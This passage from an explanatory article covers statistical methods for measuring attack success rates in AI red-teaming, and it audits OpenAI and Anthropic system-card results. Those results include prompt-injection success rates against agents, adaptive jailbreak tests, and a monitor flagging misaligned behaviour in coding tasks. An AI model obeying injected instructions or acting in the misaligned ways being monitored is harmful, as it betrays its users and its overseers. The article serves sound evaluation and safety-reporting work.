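To show that the rate is below 5%, the developer bets against the hypothesis that it is at least 5%. If the developer bets on a rate of 2%, each failed attack multiplies the stake by 0.98/0.95 = 1.032 and each success multiplies it by 0.4. The stake reaches 20 times its starting value after 97 prompts without a success, compared with 59 prompts for a test of fixed size. Being able to stop at any time therefore requires 38 extra prompts, and each success adds about 30 more.

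A developer can use a similar bet to compare two versions. If the new version is no worse, a discordant prompt is at least as likely to succeed against the old version as against the new one. The developer can multiply the stake by 1.5 for each success against only the new version and by 0.5 for each success against only the old one. The running example's split of 10 to 2 gives a final stake of 14.4, which is too small to reject, although the mid-p McNemar test gives p = 0.022. The betting test would have rejected earlier if the first eight discordant prompts had all succeeded against only the new version.

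These tests require each prompt's chance of success to stay within the range the hypothesis allows, whatever the earlier results were. Families of related prompts break this condition, but the developer can treat each family as one bet. Zhou and colleagues allow the bet to change as results come in, as long as the tester sets it before seeing the next result.

### How many prompts early stopping saves

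Published savings from stopping early are large, but they come mostly from capability tests and depend on how close the compared models are. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, applied Pocock's method to 206 models that handle images and text. Stopping once a score was known to within ±2.5 points saved 80% of the 14,400 examples. When comparing two models, the method usually saved at least 60% if they differed by more than 2 points, but pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed the full set. Successive versions of one model are often close, and the survey *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) also warns that close models may need almost the whole benchmark.

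*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops collecting responses once a Bayesian interval is narrow enough. In tests with about 200 items and ten responses each, it removed 57% to 97% of the planned responses and changed the scores by an average of 0.6 points. But the intervals only had to be 5 points wide, too wide to distinguish 4% from 6%. The tool stops less readily when the measured rate is below 1%, since rare successes may not have appeared yet. None of the nine main settings had a rate that low, but Pilditch tested this feature separately.

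*CELEUS* (2026) uses e-processes and chooses informative items with help from a smaller model. It needed 54% to 62% fewer labelled items than a standard e-process to reach an interval 5 points wide. It still needed 3,156 to 5,840 items, whereas an ordinary interval from a test of fixed size needs at most about 1,540. *CELEUS* therefore saves labelling only for a tester who needs the stronger guarantee of an e-process. That guarantee matters when a method adapts to its own results. In a synthetic test, a competing method that did so without a guarantee missed the true score 16.1% of the time instead of 5%.

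Choosing test questions adaptively may not be worth the trouble. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found on synthetic data that choosing questions at random was often competitive with adaptive rules. Knowing in advance which kind of question a model fails on can help much more. In partly simulated tests by Zhou and colleagues, an auditor with this knowledge could prove the failure in 15 to 25 observations.

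Requiring a separate guarantee for each category removes much of the saving. Hait shows that, with J equal categories, an overall interval built from separate category intervals is at least √J times as wide as a pooled one. With eight categories, matching the pooled interval's width takes at least eight times as many prompts.

### The best of many checkpoints

The checkpoint with the lowest measured attack success rate tends to look safer than it is, because its low rate is partly luck. Suppose every checkpoint has a true rate of 4% and the developer tests each on 200 prompts. If the results are independent, the lowest measured rate is on average 2.9% among three checkpoints, 2.0% among ten and 1.5% among thirty.

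The ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for picking the best checkpoint. When the true rate is 4%, the upper limit of a Wilson interval falls below it in 1.2% of single tests, but in about 12% of tests for the best of ten checkpoints. Using the same prompts for every checkpoint reduces the problem, because the results then tend to rise and fall together. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the best of ten shows a measured rate of about 2.6%.

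Researchers call this the winner's curse. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, studied it by searching for prompts that improved 11 open models' answers to mathematics and law questions. Across four combinations of subject and search method, the winning prompt scored an average of 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference. In their simulations, the excess grew with the number of candidates.

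Those figures probably overstate the winner's curse. The reference score comes from picking a candidate at random, with only slightly better odds for higher scorers. A prompt that scores 40% gets 1.1 times the weight of one that scores 30%. The winner can therefore beat the reference because it is actually better. When the researchers chose the winner on half of the questions and scored it on the other half, its average score was 0.2 to 1.8 points lower than the uncorrected figure. That difference is probably closer to the true bias.

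Splitting the prompts in this way also solves the problem for checkpoints. With 400 prompts, the developer can choose the checkpoint on 200 and measure its attack success rate on the other 200. The usual interval is then valid, because the second 200 played no part in the choice. Zhang and colleagues repeat the split many times and average the results, which uses the data more fully but needs a special bootstrap to calculate the interval. If the developer looks at the result on the second 200 and then chooses another checkpoint, those prompts have become part of the selection too.

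### When a prompt set wears out

A prompt set also becomes less useful as developers fix the attacks in it. If they block the exact wordings of the 8 attacks that succeeded against the old version, the next test gives 0 successes in 200, but the rate on fresh prompts of the same kind may still be 4%. The set can become less useful even if nobody trains on it, because a team that keeps the updates with the best scores gradually fits the model to those prompts.

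A second set that the training team has never seen guards against this only while it stays private, so the developer should restrict access to individual results and record every use of the set. Once the team has studied a prompt or patched the model against it, the developer should move that prompt to the regression tests for known attacks and replace it in the private set with a new one.

A developer can also use fresh prompts to check how worn the old set is, by running both the reference version and the new version on them. If the reference version scores 4% on both sets while the new version scores 1% on the old set and 4% on the fresh one, the improvement is probably confined to the old prompts. With 200 prompts in each set, though, the new version's 3-point gap is only 1.9 standard errors, so detecting wear of this size reliably requires larger sets.

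## Reporting results and reading published ones

Most readers of a safety report can't see the attack prompts or rerun the test, but they can check the result if the developer publishes a few counts, which don't help attackers.

### What to report

| What to report | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| Number of prompts, and number of successes against each version | Recalculate the rates and their intervals |
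| The four counts of the paired table | Rerun McNemar's test and compute an interval for the rise |
| Number of prompt families, and the size of the largest | Judge how much wider the intervals should be |
| Responses per prompt, and whether the rate is one-shot or any-of-k | Avoid comparing two different kinds of rate |
| Method and confidence level of each interval | Reproduce the interval, or replace it with a better one |
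| The judge, how many labels people checked and how many they changed | Estimate how many of the successes are real |
| System prompt, filters and sampling settings | See which system the result applies to |
| Number of comparisons made, including unpublished ones | Correct for multiple tests |
| The release rule, and the date the developer fixed it | Check that the developer didn't fit the rule to the result |

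The paired table is the most useful item because its four counts also give the number of prompts, both attack success rates and the difference between them. A developer that publishes only the two totals leaves out the information that made the difference in the running example significant.

Here is how a developer could report that example. The dates, settings and label checks are invented.

> The safety team sent the same 200 attack prompts to versions A and B, once each, with the production system prompt, a temperature of 1 and no filters. No two prompts share a template or a harmful request. Attacks succeeded 8 times against A (4.0%, 95% Wilson interval 2.0% to 7.7%) and 16 times against B (8.0%, 5.0% to 12.6%). Six prompts succeeded against both versions, 2 only against A, 10 only against B and 182 against neither. The rise is 4.0 percentage points (95% Newcombe paired interval 0.5 to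 8.1 points; two-sided mid-p McNemar test, p = 0.022). A language model judged the responses. Two people who did not know which version wrote each response then read the responses to the 12 prompts that succeeded against only one version and to 50 others, and changed no labels. The team made no other comparisons. The release rule, fixed on 24 February, a week before the test, was to release B if the interval for the rise lay wholly below 2 points, block it if the interval lay wholly above zero, and otherwise test further. The interval lies wholly above zero, so the team has blocked B.

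A reader who prefers the exact test can calculate p = 0.039 from this. The number of checked labels also matters, because finding no errors on 50 prompts is compatible with an error rate of up to about 6% on similar prompts.

### Auditing a system card

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant. The main safety test uses difficult conversations based on real use, and the score is the share of responses that don't break OpenAI's content rules. Not all of these conversations are attacks, so one minus the score is a failure rate rather than an attack success rate, but the same statistical methods apply. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change on an exact paired McNemar test.

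| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | Change in points | Asterisk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.925 | 0.934 | +0.9 | |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 0.927 | 0.957 | +3.0 | |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 0.943 | −5.7 | |
| Hate | 0.904 | 0.827 | −7.7 | |
| Self-harm | 0.884 | 0.878 | −0.6 | |
| Gore | 0.867 | 0.703 | −16.4 | Yes |
| Sexual content | 0.857 | 0.806 | −5.1 | Yes |
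| Sexual content involving minors | 0.845 | 0.810 | −3.5 | |

This is much better than a bare table of scores. OpenAI names its test, which suits two models that answer the same prompts. It also explains that the prompts are deliberately hard and that it ran the models without their outer safeguards, and it discusses both significant falls in the text. But the table gives neither the number of prompts nor the number of discordant ones, so a reader can't tell whether a missing asterisk means that the change was small or that the test had too few prompts to detect a larger one.

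For extremism, we can work out the likely number. If each prompt gets one yes-or-no result, every score is a whole number divided by the number of prompts. This code finds the set sizes up to 200 that fit all the extremism scores in the May card and in OpenAI's August update:

```python
def fitting_sizes(scores, largest=200):
    return [n for n in range(20, largest + 1)
            if all(abs(round(s * n) / n - s) < 0.000501 for s in scores)]

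print(fitting_sizes([1.000, 0.981, 0.943, 0.925, 0.906]))
# [53, 106, 159]
```

GPT-5.3 Instant had no failures, so the only discordant prompts are the ones the new model failed. With 106 prompts there would be 6 new failures (p = 0.031), and with 159 there would be 9 (p = 0.004). Either result would have been marked with an asterisk, as would the same fall on a larger set, so the set must have had 53 prompts, with 3 new failures (p = 0.25).

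This is an inference, not a published figure. It assumes one response per prompt and a 5% threshold. It also assumes no correction for testing eight categories, because the card doesn't mention one.

If it is right, the extremism test had little chance of finding a regression. The exact test needs at least six discordant prompts to reach significance, so the score would have had to fall to 0.887 to get an asterisk. If the true failure rate had risen by 5.7 points, a test of this size would have detected the rise about 8% of the time. Newcombe's interval for the change in the failure rate runs from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 15.4.

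The hate score fell even further, by 7.7 points, but got no asterisk. Both scores in that comparison fit a set of 52 prompts, with 5 failures before and 9 after, but the score for the older GPT-5.2 Instant doesn't, so this inference about the set's size is weaker. Still, if each prompt got one response, the set has at most about 200 prompts, because a 7.7-point fall would be significant in any larger set, whichever prompts failed. The sexual content score fell by only 5.1 points but got an asterisk, which requires at least 116 prompts. The asterisks therefore partly reflect how many prompts each category has.

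### "Comparable" and "directional"

OpenAI describes the new model as "comparable" to the old one in the six categories without an asterisk, and defines this as not statistically significantly different. The definition is helpful, but many readers will still think the models are about equally safe. Showing that would require an interval that lies within a stated margin, and the extremism interval would extend beyond any sensible one. It would be more accurate to say "We found three new failures in 53 prompts, too few to tell whether the model is worse."

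Testing only against the previous model can also hide a gradual decline. The card's score for sexual content involving minors fell from 0.924 to 0.908, 0.845 and then 0.810 across four models, from GPT-5.1 Instant to GPT-5.5 Instant. The failure rate therefore rose from 7.6% to 19.0%, but the card's test covers only the last step, from 0.845 to 0.810, which has no asterisk.

On a bias test with over 600 prompts, the measure of harmful stereotypes rose 40%, from 0.0072 to 0.0101. OpenAI reports no statistically meaningful difference because the models' confidence intervals overlap, though the card doesn't give the intervals. The increase may well be noise, but overlapping intervals don't rule out a significant difference, and a paired analysis of the same prompts would have been more sensitive.

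The significance of another result depends on what OpenAI counted as one trial. In long simulated conversations about emotional reliance on the chatbot, the share of unsafe messages rose from 0.5% to 3.7%, an increase OpenAI calls not statistically significant. Messages in the same conversation are related, so the test should treat each conversation as a cluster, but the card doesn't say whether it did.

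The jailbreak test in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Instant system card uses simulated attackers that adapt over several turns, and the card plots how often the model withstands them as their budget grows. GPT-5.5 Instant did worse than GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI describes the results, including this regression, as "directional rather than definitive" because it is still changing the test and expects more variance at high budgets.

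That's a reasonable warning about the size of the change. But "directional" implies that the direction is informative, and here it is towards less safety. With an interval for the difference, readers could have judged how seriously to take it. A release rule would also have specified what to do with a result like this, and the obvious response is to test further. To OpenAI's credit, it published an unfavourable result that it could have left out as unfinished.

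### OpenAI's later cards

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August update, includes new scores for the two models in the May comparison. Many are very different.

| Test | GPT-5.3 Instant, May | GPT-5.3 Instant, August | GPT-5.5 Instant, May | GPT-5.5 Instant, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.904 | 1.000 | 0.827 | 1.000 |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 0.943 | 0.943 | 0.925 |
| Gore | 0.867 | 0.812 | 0.703 | 0.604 |
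| Self-harm, simulated conversations | 0.924 | 0.816 | 0.913 | 0.839 |
| Self-harm, images | 0.993 | 0.871 | 0.982 | 0.868 |

OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change, so readers shouldn't compare scores across cards. In the table, one model's score for self-harm images fell by 12 points between documents, more than most of the differences between models in the May card. The 7.7-point gap on hate disappeared. The August hate scores, unlike the May ones, are consistent with a set of 57 prompts, so OpenAI probably changed the prompts and perhaps the grader too.

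The two categories with asterisks in May improved in later updates to GPT-5.5 Instant. By June, the score for gore had risen from 0.604 to 0.827 and the score for sexual content from 0.836 to 0.970. The score for sexual content involving minors also rose, from 0.829 to 0.939, although its earlier fall had no asterisk. A developer that stopped investigating because the result was called "comparable" would have missed that a large improvement was possible.

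The August update gives less statistical detail than OpenAI gave in May. OpenAI still says which changes are significant, but it doesn't mark them with asterisks in the safety tables or name the test it used. For GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two new models, it reports significant falls in the scores for gore (0.827 to 0.765), sexual content (0.970 to 0.914) and self-harm in simulated conversations (0.967 to 0.901). It says online experiments showed no increase in undesirable responses on self-harm, but gives no figures, so readers can't tell how large an increase the experiments could have detected.

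OpenAI's wording also favours good news. In tests of safeguards for users under 18, it lists "gains" on age-restricted goods and sexual content, then reports that no differences were statistically significant. In the main test, it describes non-significant falls as "comparable".

One of those under-18 results, a rise in the eating-disorder score from 0.635 to 0.808, is hard to reconcile with the statement that it was not significant. Another model in the same row scored 0.637. If each prompt has one yes-or-no result, the same set can produce both 0.635 and 0.637 only if it has more than 330 prompts, and with that many, a 17-point rise would be significant whichever prompts changed. The scores may average several responses per prompt, some responses may be missing, or the statement may be a mistake. Knowing the number of prompts and responses would settle the question.

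The GPT-6 cards from September are better in some places. For the fixed set of jailbreaks described earlier, OpenAI gives a 95% interval for every score. On cybersecurity attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59.0% (53.9% to 64.1%) and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% (88.4% to 94.4%). Astra resists these attacks better under any reasonable choice of interval.

The intervals are more useful for closer comparisons. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, refused 87.5% of the same attacks (83.8% to 90.5%). OpenAI doesn't state the sample size or the interval method, but the scores for Luna and GPT-6 Sol, another model in the family, are all consistent with sets of 400 prompts, and their intervals match a Wilson interval with a correction that widens it slightly. If Astra's set was about the same size, the 4-point gap between Luna and Astra is about 1.9 standard errors when the results aren't paired by prompt, which is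 just short of significance. Paired counts could settle whether the gap is significant, but the table doesn't include them.

Elsewhere in the same card, two counts are enough to test a paired difference without the paired table. OpenAI replayed 50,319 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol, and a monitor flagged serious misaligned behaviour 42 times for the new model and 66 times for the old one. If each model's flags fall on different tasks and no task was flagged for both models, the discordant tasks (those flagged for only one model) split 66 to 42 and p is about 0.03. If some tasks were flagged for both, the split would be more uneven and p smaller. The fall is therefore significant, provided the tasks are independent and the monitor treats both models alike.

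Other claims are harder to check. The appendix on GPT-6 Sol and Luna describes the declines on extremism and on sexual content involving minors as not statistically significant, without naming a test. The main card reports "no material regressions" on past jailbreaks, but doesn't define "material" or give the number of jailbreaks.

Summaries also leave out details. OpenAI's announcement repeats the 91.5% and 59% without their intervals, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra "significantly more robust" without giving a figure. "Significantly" may not refer to a statistical test here. Fortune (2026) quotes a disclaimer from the launch post that evaluation scores are "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result over several reasoning settings. Reporting the maximum tends to overstate the model's performance, as picking the best of many checkpoints does. Two Stanford researchers,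 Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told the magazine that the system card doesn't always explain properly how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

### How Anthropic reports its results

Anthropic's summaries are sometimes more direct about regressions. In its September card, Anthropic writes that Claude Mythos 5.1 mishandled single-message harmful requests "somewhat more often" than its recent predecessors. It doesn't dismiss the change as insignificant, but the summary doesn't give its size. Anthropic also classifies a test of AI-run influence campaigns as inconclusive, because the model's scores were near the top of the scale and the targets were simulated people. Allowing an "inconclusive" verdict keeps a weak test from counting as a pass.

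But Anthropic uses some of the same loose language as OpenAI. The summary describes a slightly lower score on factual questions as "within error bars", which doesn't test the difference when both models answer the same questions. In its July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says the model performs "comparably" to Claude Opus 4.8 on safeguards, the same word that caused trouble in OpenAI's card.

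Anthropic's reporting of repeated attacks is a good example to follow. The February card for Claude Opus 4.6 covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page. According to VentureBeat, the card breaks down the attack success rate by product, number of attempts and whether safeguards were on.

| Setting | Attempts | Attack success rate |
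|---|---|---|
| Coding environment, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |

A developer that published only one of these figures could have made the same model look immune or highly vulnerable. The breakdown also shows that some attacks are more likely to succeed than others. If every attack on the graphical interface had a 17.8% chance of success per attempt, practically all of them would have succeeded within 200 independent attempts, but about a fifth did not.

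The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5's browser agent in 129 test scenarios. If the scenarios are independent, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the attack success rate is 2.3%. This is a strong result, but it doesn't support the headline, especially since real attackers can look for scenarios outside the test set.

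Both companies also publish results from tests by the security firm Gray Swan, with up to 15 attempts per attack. The Decoder gives a success rate of 2.0% for Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. OpenAI gives 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, on 1,810 selected attacks. Each pair compares the two versions fairly if the conditions stayed the same. To rank Opus 5 against Astra, a reader would also need to know that Gray Swan used the same attacks and judge for both, and that the two companies had comparable safeguards switched on.

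The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, finds that OpenAI's cards lack much of what Anthropic's contain, but a longer card doesn't necessarily make a particular comparison sound. OpenAI's May card names the right test but omits the counts, so readers can't check the result. OpenAI later reported 42 flags against 66, which is enough for a reader to run the test in a minute.
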